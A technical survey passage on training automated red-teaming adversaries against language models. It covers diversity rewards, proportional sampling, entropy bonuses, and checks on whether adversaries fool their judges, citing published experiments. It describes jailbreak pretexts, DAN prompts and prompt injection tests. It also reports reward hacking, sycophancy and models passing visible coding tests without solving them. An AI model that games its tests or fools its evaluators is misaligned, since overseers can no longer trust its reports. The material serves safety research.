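At a weight of 2, training makes the unusual failure more likely and the familiar success less likely. Both earn the same total reward at a weight of 1.25, and above that the failure earns more. Multiplying instead of adding prevents this, because a failed attack then earns nothing, however unusual it is.

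A small novelty weight can also mislead the adversary when every attack in a group fails. The rewards then differ only in novelty, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the weight. If half the failures have a novelty of 0.1 and half 0.9, their advantages are −1 and +1 whether the weight is 2 or 0.001. Early in training, when most groups fail completely, much of what the adversary learns is to be unusual. Multiplying novelty by the success reward gives such groups no signal, which slows learning but doesn't push the adversary in the wrong direction.

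In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) had mixed results when they added a diversity term to the reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to attack other models in pursuit of any goal described in words, such as getting the target to write malware. The diversity term rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model, and it had the same weight as the success term. When the target and judge were also Qwen3-8B, the term slightly reduced success on the training goals, but it raised success on new goals and made the successful attacks more varied. When the researchers added the term to their best configuration, which had reached 85% success on the training goals without it, training collapsed and the success rate became very low.

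They call the collapse inexplicable and lacked the computing budget to investigate. The weighting may have contributed. The paper gives the reward for success as 1.0 in its main text but as 0.2 in its account of these experiments. If 0.2 is right, a failed attack scores higher than a successful one whenever its similarity to the reference attacks is lower by more than 0.2. But the configuration that improved had the same reward, so the weighting can't be the whole explanation. The collapsed run also used a different target and judge, Gemma-3-12b, and went through the training data three times instead of once, so any drift had longer to build up.

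Measuring distance from a fixed set of reference attacks doesn't reward new attacks for differing from one another, so the adversary could do well by repeating one text that is unlike all the references, such as gibberish.

### Assigning varied goals

Developers can get some of the variety before training starts. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, had an ordinary language model write a varied list of goals, then trained the adversary to achieve them.

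The ordinary model writes each goal together with a success criterion, which a language-model judge receives as a yes-or-no question. If the goal is to make the target tell users to exercise, the question might be whether the reply urges daily exercise. The judge's probability of "yes" is the success reward. The adversary also receives a simple example attack for its goal and gets a higher reward when its own attack is similar to the example, which keeps attacks on different goals distinct.

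This still leaves the adversary free to use one trick for every goal, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column. Beutel and colleagues therefore have it make five attempts at each goal in training. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and each later attempt earns

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

To stop the adversary from earning this reward by changing the subject, they remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. They find the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in the batch, then remove the component along those directions from each new attack's embedding. What remains should mostly reflect style. They multiply the rewards for success, closeness to the example, difference and brevity, so that the adversary can't score well while neglecting any of them. Without the brevity term, it could make its attacks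 seem more different by padding them with arbitrary text.

In the test on unsafe replies, GPT-3.5-sized adversaries attacked GPT-4 Turbo. The diversity scores come from cosine similarities, and higher scores mean more varied attacks. The style score uses the embeddings with the goal removed.

| Adversary | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
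| Rewarded for unsafe replies only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal rewards, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goal rewards, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, with difference in style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last adversary's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of the adversary rewarded only for unsafe replies, but its style score was almost ten times as high. The curiosity result is less certain, because its success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points across three training runs. When the researchers read the curiosity adversary's attacks, they found them fairly uniform despite the higher diversity score. This is to be expected, because the curiosity method spreads its variety over the course of training and the test sampled only the finished adversaries.

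The table's success column counts any reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as unsafe, which obscures a failure in the method's first step. The attacks largely did not follow their assigned goals. Judged by the goals' own criteria, the adversary with one attempt succeeded 15% of the time, and those with several attempts succeeded 3% of the time. For this test, the success reward was the *average* of the goal score and the moderation score, so an adversary could earn 0.5 by eliciting an unsafe reply on the wrong subject. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the other rewards together. Multiplying these two scores as well would have removed the reward for off-topic replies, but so few attacks met both conditions that the adversary might have had little to learn from.

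A second test, on prompt injection, measured success only by the goal's criterion, and the adversaries did pursue their goals. The success rate rose from 2% before training to 32% with one attempt and 35% with several attempts and the style reward. Overall diversity stayed at 0.20 to 0.21, close to the untrained adversary's 0.23. Style diversity was 0.56 with one attempt and 0.62 with several, a difference well within the variation between runs.

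The system from NVIDIA goes further and assigns the strategy as well. For each goal, a large model writes 100 specific examples and 20 ways of disguising the request, and the adversary is told to use one example and one disguise. Without any diversity reward, the adversary's successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's. A developer who assigns strategies this way gets variety across the list but can't expect the adversary to discover strategies outside it.

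### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

A more fundamental change is to stop asking for the highest average reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs

If only three attacks earn anything, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, then Z is 1.8 and the ideal adversary uses them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. An adversary that maximizes its average reward would use only the first.

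The usual way to train a GFlowNet language model is the trajectory balance loss. A trajectory is the sequence of steps that builds an output, which for text means one token after another. For each attack, the loss is

( ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x) )²

The loss is zero for every attack only if π(x) equals R(x)/Z for every attack x. Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts, which nobody can compute, so training has to learn Z as an extra number alongside the adversary's weights.

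A bad estimate of Z can reverse an update. Suppose the adversary writes the second of the attacks above 10% of the time, when it should write it 33% of the time. With the correct Z of 1.8, the bracket is ln(1.8 × 0.1 / 0.6) = −1.2, and reducing the loss makes the attack more likely. If Z is wrongly estimated at 18, the bracket is +1.1, and reducing the loss makes the attack less likely. The error affects every attack in the batch in the same direction, much as omitting the baseline does in REINFORCE.

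Noisy rewards make this worse, partly because the loss uses the logarithm of the reward. If the judge's score for a reply varies between 0.01 and 0.02, ln R changes by 0.69, as much as if the score had gone from 0.4 to 0.8. Noise in the score of a failed attack can therefore affect the loss as much as a real difference between two promising attacks.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove Z by comparing attacks in pairs:

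( ln [π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − ln [R(x₁)/R(x₂)] )²

Z is the same for both attacks, so it cancels. If one attack earns twice the reward of another, the loss is zero when the adversary writes the first twice as often. To reduce the effect of noise, the algorithm ignores pairs whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.65. The adversary can still learn the right ratio for such a pair, because the algorithm compares each attack with others.

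A third change deals with gibberish, which toxicity classifiers often score at 0.2 or 0.3. Under proportional sampling, the number of texts with a given reward matters as well as the reward itself. If there are 1,000 good attacks with a reward of 0.9 and a million nonsense texts with a reward of 0.2, even a perfectly trained adversary would write a good attack less than 0.5% of the time. Kwon and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities that a reference model gives to an attack's seven least likely tokens, and remove the attack's reward if the average falls below a threshold.

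They trained small Qwen adversaries against a Qwen chat model of the same size, then had each adversary write 1,024 attacks. To measure variety, they grouped the successful attacks by embedding similarity and counted the groups.

| Method | Successful attacks | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with a curiosity bonus | 37% | 4 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

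The successful attacks still repeat a lot, averaging seven in each of the 134 groups. The size of the improvement depends on how the attacks are grouped. The new method found about seven times as many groups as the ordinary GFlowNet in one comparison, but four to five times as many under a different clustering algorithm.

In a separate test that didn't rely on counting groups, the researchers trained the target to refuse one adversary's attacks and then tried another's. After the target had trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's still worked. In the reverse case, only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's did. This is better evidence of breadth than any similarity score, at least for this small target.

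### Whether the gain comes from the target distribution

A GFlowNet's target distribution is quite different from the optimum of KL-penalized training, which is proportional to π₀(x) e^(R(x)/β). Suppose two attacks have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the untrained adversary writes the first a hundred times as often as the second. With β at 0.1, the ideal KL-penalized adversary writes the first about 270 times as often as the second, while the ideal GFlowNet writes it 1.2 times as often.

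Most of that gap comes from the reference probability, π₀, and the rest from how sharply each formula responds to reward. Using a GFlowNet matters less, because training with a KL penalty can have the same ideal distribution. If the reward in the KL formula is ln R and β is 1, the optimum becomes π₀(x) R(x). Earlier GFlowNets for red teaming aimed for a distribution of this kind, multiplying the reward by the reference probability to avoid gibberish, so they inherit the reference model's tendencies too.

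Kwon and colleagues varied the target distribution and the loss separately. The table gives the number of distinct groups of successful attacks.

| What the adversary aims for | Learned Z | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 |
| Reward × reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Reward, with a limit on the whole text's improbability | 65 | 78 |
| Reward, with a limit on its least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

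Replacing the reference probability with the limit on unlikely tokens multiplied the count by about five with either loss. Changing the loss while keeping that limit raised the count from 67 to 108. Most of the gain therefore comes from changing the target distribution so that the reference model is used only to exclude gibberish, not to rank every attack.

The remaining gain does not require the pairwise form. When the researchers replaced Z with the mean or median of the batch, they got 106 and 110 groups, compared with 108 for the pairwise form. Ignoring pairs with similar rewards raised the pairwise count to 121 and the success rate from 83% to 92%. The three runs of the full method had a standard deviation of about 13 groups, so the increase in groups could be chance.

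The algebra points the same way. For attacks freshly written by the adversary, the average gradient of the pairwise loss is proportional to

average of ∇ln π(x) × (error of x − average error), where error = ln π(x) − ln R(x)

Descending this gradient is the same as applying REINFORCE with a baseline to a reward of ln R(x) − ln π(x). The −ln π(x) term is an entropy bonus on the whole text, and it is larger for texts the policy is less likely to write. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm with that reward and the same limit on gibberish should therefore update the policy in the same direction. Kwon and colleagues didn't test this, and the equivalence isn't exact for the third of each batch that they drew from a store of earlier successes. PPO's weaker result in their experiments thus reflects its different objective more than any weakness of reinforcement learning.

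### Why random tokens are not enough

An entropy bonus is part of what makes proportional sampling work, but adding one to GRPO may not be enough to keep the attacks varied. The usual bonus applies to individual tokens. A token's entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how unpredictable it is, from zero when one token is certain to ln 2, or about 0.69, when two are equally likely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave AdvGRPO a bonus of this kind, which mainly produced a wider range of pretexts. It covered the first five tokens of each attack, where the adversary usually commits to a strategy. It applied only when the average entropy fell below 2, and its weight grew as the adversary's average reward fell. Entropy stayed moderate with a maximum weight of 0.1, but at 0.15 it shot up and the adversary wrote incoherent text.

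Even at the workable setting, the bonus cut attack success from 84% to 73%. The researchers also tried on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which adds no bonus. It estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two kinds of update so that their effects cancel. Success stayed at 84%, but nearly every attack still began by describing a thriller or crime novel. The adversary's strategy barely varied even though its tokens were still fairly random. OPEFO had little to correct because the two effects were already almost in balance.

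Both can be true because an adversary can earn a large entropy bonus by rewording one pretext, without giving up the strategy that brings in the reward. The adversary trained without any entropy control ended with an average entropy of 1.02 per token, or 51 over 50 tokens, which is as much randomness as an even choice among 10²² texts. An even choice among ten strategies would add only ln 10, or 2.3. Restricting the bonus to five tokens is of limited help, since there are many ways to begin describing a novel.

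The curiosity experiments had similar results. An entropy bonus alone slightly increased the distance between embeddings and had no effect on Self-BLEU, while the novelty rewards improved both.

In proportional sampling, the entropy term also counts rewordings separately, so a strategy with many working variants gets more of the probability. The reward enters as a logarithm with no extra weight, so if one strategy earns half the reward of another, each of its texts is half as likely. In GRPO, by contrast, a small entropy bonus has to offset advantages that consistently favour the leading strategy.

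Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding an attack for using a different strategy from the rest of its group, or training the adversary with several different instructions, but they tested neither idea.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends first on whether the developer wants a collection of attacks or an adversary to reuse. A developer who wants to find as many failures as possible in one model can reasonably use a novelty reward based on the most similar past attacks, provided they save every successful attack during training. The finished adversary may be repetitive, but that does little harm if nobody plans to use it again.

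An adversary that must supply varied attacks on demand, for instance as training data, needs variety in its final policy. Proportional sampling has the best published result here, but that result covers only single-message attacks on a very small model. For larger targets, there is better evidence for training the adversary to make several different attempts at each goal. No experiment has compared these two methods with DiveR-CT on the same target.

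Whichever method they use, developers can start by assigning the adversary varied goals, and varied strategies too if they have a good list. This adds little overhead and doesn't destabilize training. They also need to check success against each goal's criterion, since an adversary can ignore its instructions and still have a high success rate.

A novelty reward should depend on success, either by multiplying the two scores or by rewarding novelty only in attacks above a success threshold. If nearly all attacks fail at first, it is safer to train on success alone until most groups contain a few successes, then add the novelty reward. An entropy bonus can keep the adversary's wording from becoming rigid, but it is a poor substitute for any of these methods.

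To compare training settings, a developer can train several adversaries with each setting, have every adversary write the same number of attacks, and count the distinct attacks that succeed. Separate scores for success and diversity can both be high even when the successful attacks are all alike and the varied ones all fail.

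## Checking whether the adversary is fooling the judge

The success rate can rise because the adversary has learned to defeat the target or because it has learned to elicit harmless replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. Both earn the same reward, so nothing in the training loop distinguishes them.

When few attacks succeed, even a fairly accurate judge can reward more failures than successes. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of those but also counts 2% of the failures as successes. Out of 10,000 attacks, 100 succeed and the judge rewards 90 of them. It also rewards 198 of the 9,900 failures. Only 90 of the 288 rewarded attacks, or 31%, actually succeeded, and this is before training starts to favour attacks that the judge gets wrong.

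The same judge's rewards are much more reliable when attacks succeed more often. If 10% of attacks truly succeed, 83% of the rewarded attacks are real successes, and if half succeed, 98% are. The judge's errors therefore do the most damage when few attacks succeed, as happens early in training and against well-defended targets, including targets that have just trained on the adversary's own attacks.

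Training mainly amplifies the judge's systematic errors. A one-off mistake gives the adversary nothing to repeat, but if the judge reliably misreads one kind of reply, the adversary can keep collecting the reward. Suppose one attack in a thousand follows a pattern that draws harmless replies, and the judge wrongly flags 90% of those replies as harmful. If the adversary can change only how often it uses this pattern, the best KL-penalized policy at a penalty weight of 0.1 uses it in 86% of attacks. The measured success rate rises from 2.9% to 78%, while the real rate falls from 1% to 0.14% because the adversary has mostly stopped using the attacks that worked.

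### Exploits on both sides

An adversary can exploit any part of the scoring, not just the verdict on harm. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam's adversary against a frozen target, only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed prompt's harmful or benign label. Half of the seeds were benign, so an adversary that ignored its seeds and wrote only harmful requests would have kept the label 50% of the time.

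Even the 60% may be too high, because a classifier checks only whether the label matches. A rewrite that replaces one harmful request with an unrelated one still counts as faithful. This adversary kept returning to disinformation campaigns whatever the seed, which suggests that some of the rewrites counted as faithful had also dropped the seed's request.

AdvGRPO's adversary instead tended to answer the harmful request itself. If the target merely continues or tidies up that answer, its reply may look like a serious failure even though the adversary supplied the harmful part. The formatting rule against this lowers only the score for the adversary's writing, not the more heavily weighted score for the target's reply. It also wouldn't catch an answer written in plain paragraphs.

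The target can also raise its reward by misleading the judge, since it is rewarded more when the judge finds less harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit non-Latin letters, which makes it harder for the target to do this by switching languages, but it could still use Indonesian or Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet. Rules like these take little compute and are predictable, but each one closes only the loophole its designers thought of.

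### Scoring one reply or comparing two

How a judge is asked for its verdict may also affect how easy it is to exploit. Paulus and colleagues tested this in AdvGame with two versions of the same judge, a language model that grades replies from 0 to 10. One version graded two replies side by side, and the other graded each reply separately. In both versions, the reply with the higher grade won, and the loss used only which reply won.

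During training, separate grading gave higher validation rewards for both adversary and target, but each run used its own judge, so the rewards were not comparable across runs. The team then tested the finished targets with GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. The tests used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, here disguised by existing attack methods; WildJailbreak, which contains requests disguised with tactics from real users' conversations; and DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions.

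| Test of the target, Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | Replies graded together | Replies graded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 30.8% |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Helpfulness score, ArenaHard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 56.3 |

Separate grading still made the target much safer than the original, but attacks succeeded two to four times as often as after side-by-side grading.

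Comparisons cancel any bias that applies equally to both replies, but this can't explain the result. The separate grades were also used only to rank the replies, so a shared bias cancelled there too. For example, if the judge adds two points for a polite tone and both replies are polite, the ranking doesn't change.

A better explanation is that a second reply gives the judge something to compare the first against. Suppose one reply deserves a 7 and the other a 6, and each separate grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The worse reply then gets the higher grade 32% of the time. If grading the replies together gives their errors a correlation of 0.8, that falls to 15%. Seeing both replies may also expose tricks, since an evasive answer that seems acceptable by itself can look empty next to one that offers useful, safe information.

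Paulus and colleagues attribute the gap to reward hacking, though they don't claim it will always appear. Their test can't distinguish hacking from ordinary noise, since a judge that often picks the wrong winner would also produce a weaker target. To separate the two, human raters would have to grade saved replies from different stages of training. If the judge's grades kept rising while the human ratings stayed flat or fell, the target would be exploiting the judge.

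When the team used side-by-side grading with GRPO, the target became safer but noticeably less useful, so their main GRPO results use separate grades. Comparisons can also introduce errors, such as a preference for whichever reply comes first. The judge's size may matter too. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave higher rewards than a 32-billion-parameter one, which Paulus and colleagues again read as a possible sign of hacking.

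### A second judge

The simplest check is to score the finished adversary with a judge that it never trained against. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compute the training reward and a separate classifier, built on Llama 2 for HarmBench, to score the final test. On that test, their best adversary achieved 91% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1, compared with 60% before training. The adversary had no chance to learn the second judge's peculiarities, so most of this gain is probably real.

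A second judge helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example at the start, suppose an attack counts only if two equally accurate judges both flag it. If their errors are independent, the share of counted attacks that really succeeded rises from 31% to 95%. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the share is 45%. Judges from different model families are less likely to share errors, but they may have learned from similar data.

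Developers also need to keep at least one judge out of the reward. If the reward uses both judges, training will favor replies that fool both.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues offer three lines of evidence that Self-RedTeam's safety gains are not just errors by its training judge, a classifier called WildGuard. For the first, they trained a 7-billion-parameter target with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. The new target did better than the original on eight of eleven measures, tied on one, and did slightly worse on the two that test whether it answers benign requests. It should have scored worse overall if the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard. This is good evidence against a weakness peculiar to WildGuard, but it wouldn't reveal an error that the two classifiers share.

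They also ran three automated attack methods that were not used in training, and scored them with different judges. This is their strongest evidence because both the attacks and the judges were new. For the same target, the success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% with one method and from 55.5% to 33.6% with another. With the third, which holds a conversation over several turns, it fell only from 88% to 80%. That test used 50 harmful requests, so the improvement is only four requests and could be chance.

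Their last argument relies on four benchmarks, including DAN, that they say are scored against fixed labels rather than by a guard model. But the labels only establish that the model should refuse a prompt. A harmfulness or refusal classifier still judges whether it did, according to the paper's own description of its testing. The Llama model's rate of safe replies also fell from 97.1% to 95.8% on StrongREJECT, one of the four benchmarks, although the paper claims that every model improved on all of them.

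Paulus and colleagues incidentally provided another test when they used Self-RedTeam as a baseline for AdvGame. They scored the published 7-billion-parameter target with GPT-4o. The table shows attack success before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Benchmark | Scored by Liu, Jiang and colleagues | Scored by Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
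| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, both teams found that training cut attack success by 40% to 50%. On DAN, the improvement disappeared. The change of judge is an obvious possible cause, though the two teams may also have generated the replies under different settings. Scoring one saved set of replies with both judges would show whether the judge made the difference.

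This evidence shows that the target became safer in most respects, but it doesn't show how many of the adversary's successes during training were real. A target can learn something useful from attacks even if the judge mislabels many of them.

### Human readers and fixed labels

People can check the adversary's successes directly by reading a random sample of the attacks that the judge rewarded. In the opening example, a sample of 100 would show that only about 31 had really succeeded. Sampling from all attacks would be less useful, because 100 of them would include only about three that the judge had rewarded. Successes that the judge missed are harder to find, because they make up only about one in a thousand unrewarded attacks.

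The readers also need samples from several stages of training. An error that is rare in the first batch can account for most of the rewards later, so an audit at the start is weak evidence about the finished adversary. If the attacks have become repetitive, a reader can group similar ones and check a few from each group.

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues report an audit of this kind from a project at Amazon. Three security researchers each labeled 100 randomly chosen pairs of attacks and replies. They agreed with all of the judge's safe labels and 96% of its unsafe ones. Labels from a second language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched 98% of the judge's safe labels and 97% of its unsafe ones. The judge was evidently reliable on these replies, but the audit covered only the search for failures in the original model, when failures were common.

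Training doesn't need a judge when a program can check the outcome. A program can check whether an agent sent an email to the wrong address or whether a reply contains a planted password, but not whether an essay is dangerous. Developers who train an adversary on open-ended harm can include some goals that a program can check. If success rises on the judged goals but not on the checkable ones, a likely reason is that the adversary is fooling the judge.

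### Adversaries that attack the judge

Developers can also train an adversary to find the judge's errors and then repair the judge. Most of this work concerns reward models, which are judges trained on pairs of replies where people have marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Like an adversary facing a fixed judge, the chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, even though nobody intended it to do so.

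Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe Adv-RM, which identifies errors by comparing two reward models. Call the score from the model under attack R₁ and the score from the second model R₂. If R₁ is above the average for ordinary replies to the same prompt, the adversary earns

R₁ − λR₂

where λ is usually greater than 1. Otherwise it earns R₁ minus a constant large enough to make this outcome worse than any reply above the average. The next table uses λ = 2 and scores on a scale where the average is 0.

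| Reply | R₁ | R₂ | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models agree | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Bad, and both models agree | −1 | −2 | −1 minus the constant |
| Bad, but the first model is fooled | 1.5 | −2 | 5.5 |

The adversary could also earn 5.5 with a good reply that the second model wrongly scores low. To check how well disagreement predicts a bad reply, Bukharin and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human opinion. Among ordinary replies, disagreement had almost no relation to quality (a correlation of −0.05). Among the adversary's replies, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of error mainly when it is large.

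In this setting, an attack succeeded if the first model scored the reply above average while the stand-in scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. Given four tries per prompt, the adversary succeeded on all 128 test prompts, compared with about 1% for the best existing method. It also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of these models gave high scores to replies with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

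To repair the reward model, the team paired each successful attack with an ordinary reply and marked the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and a chatbot could train for three times as many steps before it began to exploit the reward model.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the general approach. Chatbots trained with adversarially hardened reward models tended to drift less from their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their replies. Hardening the reward models further did not significantly change those preferences.

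Adv-RM can find only errors on which the two reward models disagree. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained on similar data will miss the same exploits. If both prefer flattery, for example, a flattering reply creates no disagreement, so the adversary gets no reward for it.

The method replaces the second reward model with an Auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability, A, that a reply is genuinely good. An adversary, the Hacker, receives the reward model's score plus a multiple of ln A, so it does best with replies that get both a high score and a high A. A KL penalty keeps its text plausible. The Auditor trains on replies that people preferred, labelled as good, and a selection of the Hacker's replies, labelled as exploits.

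The selection matters because some of the Hacker's high-scoring replies may simply be good. The program gives each one a suspicion score,

(1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's reply outscores the human-preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected replies' scores. C measures how closely, in the reward model's activations, the direction from the rejected reply to the Hacker's matches the direction from the rejected reply to the preferred one. If the rejected reply scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's reply resembles a better version of what people liked, and its suspicion score is 0.2. If C is 0.1, the high score comes from something else, and the suspicion score is 1.8.

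Once trained, the Auditor stays fixed during RLHF, and the program multiplies each reward by A, the Auditor's estimated probability that the reply is genuine, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a reply that scores 4 but has a 5% chance of being genuine gets 0.2, while a reply that scores 2 and has a 95% chance gets 1.9. This works only for positive scores. A reply that scores −2 would get a higher reward by looking like an exploit, so a developer would have to shift the scores above zero first.

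Beigi and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing the visible tests for a programming task without solving it.

| Reward during RLHF | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
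| Repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's replies reduced both exploits more than Adv-RM did, which fits the argument about shared errors. Adjusting the rewards with the Auditor worked even better, with almost no loss of helpfulness. But the model still gamed 18.4% of the programming tasks, nearly five times the rate before RLHF. The fixed Auditor is also a judge that the chatbot can learn to evade. Beigi and colleagues expect it to resist this because the Hacker had already tried to evade it, which is reasonable but depends on how thoroughly the Hacker searched. GPT-4 classified which solutions counted as gaming, so these figures rely on a judge too.

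ARES looks for cases where the target and its reward model both fail, leaving nothing to correct the target during training. A language model called the Safety Mentor assembles each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes one harmful and one safe reply. A judge scores the target's own reply for harm, while the reward model scores the two prepared replies. ARES then makes the ingredients of successful attacks more likely to appear again, instead of training the Mentor with reinforcement learning. Each success raises an ingredient's probability by up to 40% before rescaling, and the increase is larger when the judge finds more harm and the reward model gives a higher score.

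Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model, using the replies that fooled it, and then use it to retrain the target on the prompts that had worked. The order matters because an unrepaired reward model would keep rewarding some of the harmful replies. In a small model already trained with ordinary RLHF, the repairs raised the share of safe replies on HarmBench from 75% to 95%. When the team repaired only the target, using 3,000 successful prompts, the share was 86%. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 samples, so repairing the reward model seems to help beyond adding data. Wrong refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%.

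The judge's errors can reach the target indirectly, because the judge helps select the examples that repair the reward model, and the target trains on the reward model's scores. The judge also scores the final safety tests. Liang and colleagues argue that the project's judge can't distort the result, because the target doesn't train on the judge's own scores, but this overlooks both of these roles.

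A second search of the repaired system found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%, but some or even most of the remaining failures could be the judge's errors. If 63.5% of the audited replies were labelled unsafe and people disagreed with 4% of those labels, the judge had wrongly flagged about 6.5% of the replies that were actually safe. At that rate, even a system that never failed would appear to fail in 6.5% of attempts, which is more than the 4.3% found. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower in the second search, perhaps because clear refusals are easy to recognise. Liang and colleagues describe many of the remaining failures as ambiguous cases, which need a human reader most.

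## Rewards from a discriminator that is trained alongside

An adversary can exploit a fixed judge because the judge is never retrained on the examples that fool it. Retraining would help, but usually someone has to label the new examples. If the goal is to write text that resembles a collection of real examples, the judge can be a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the generator's output from the real examples. The source of each text is known, so the program can label the texts automatically and retrain the discriminator after every batch. The generator gets a reward when the discriminator classifies its output as real. This makes the generator an adversary of the judge, with no separate target model.

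### The objective and the two generator losses

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this arrangement in 2014 as the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks act on the same quantity:

V = average of ln D(x) over real examples + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated ones

The discriminator tries to raise V and the generator tries to lower it. For a fixed generator, as *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) sets out, the best possible discriminator is

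D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

A text that is four times as common among the real examples as in the generator's output gets 0.8. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, every text gets 0.5.

The generator affects only the second term, so under the objective as written it minimises ln(1 − D). The usual alternative is to minimise −ln D. Both losses fall as D rises, but their gradients differ. The discriminator computes an unbounded score, a, and converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The gradient with respect to a is −D for the first loss and −(1 − D) for the second.

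| Chance of being real, D | Gradient of ln(1 − D) | Gradient of −ln D |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 99% | −0.99 | −0.01 |

When the discriminator gives an output a 1% chance of being real, the second loss gives the generator a gradient 99 times as large as the first. The first loss is called saturating because it is nearly flat when the generator is poor, which is when a large gradient would help most. The second is called non-saturating.

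With images, this gradient passes from the discriminator through the image to the generator. It can't pass through text, so a text generator receives only a numerical reward. Reversing the sign of the saturating loss gives −ln(1 − D), the same formula that Perez and colleagues used to reward harmful replies. Raising D from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to that reward but 2.3 to ln D. When every output in a group scores badly, GRPO cancels most of this difference in scale because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

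### SeqGAN

Yu and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2016 with SeqGAN, using D itself as the reward in a REINFORCE update. The discriminator could score only finished sentences, so after each word the generator sampled several completions of the sentence, and their average score became that word's reward. Suppose four completions after the fifth word score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and four after the sixth average 0.5. The fifth word's reward is then 0.2 and the sixth's is 0.5. These averages estimate each word's value without a trained critic, but a 20-word sentence requires 76 extra completions, four after each word except the last.

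Yu and colleagues pretrained both networks before training them in alternation. They first trained the generator on real text by maximum likelihood, the ordinary method of making each actual next word more probable, and then trained the discriminator on real text and the generator's output. When they alternated many generator updates with each discriminator update, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when the discriminator caught up after every generator update.

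The SeqGAN paper used a network with random weights, the oracle, to generate 10,000 artificial sequences as the "real" data. The oracle could then calculate exactly how improbable each sequence from a trained generator was. The average was 9.04 for likelihood training and 8.74 for SeqGAN, where lower is better. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry also judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems. They attributed 60% of the real poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of those from likelihood training.

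### The same idea for actions

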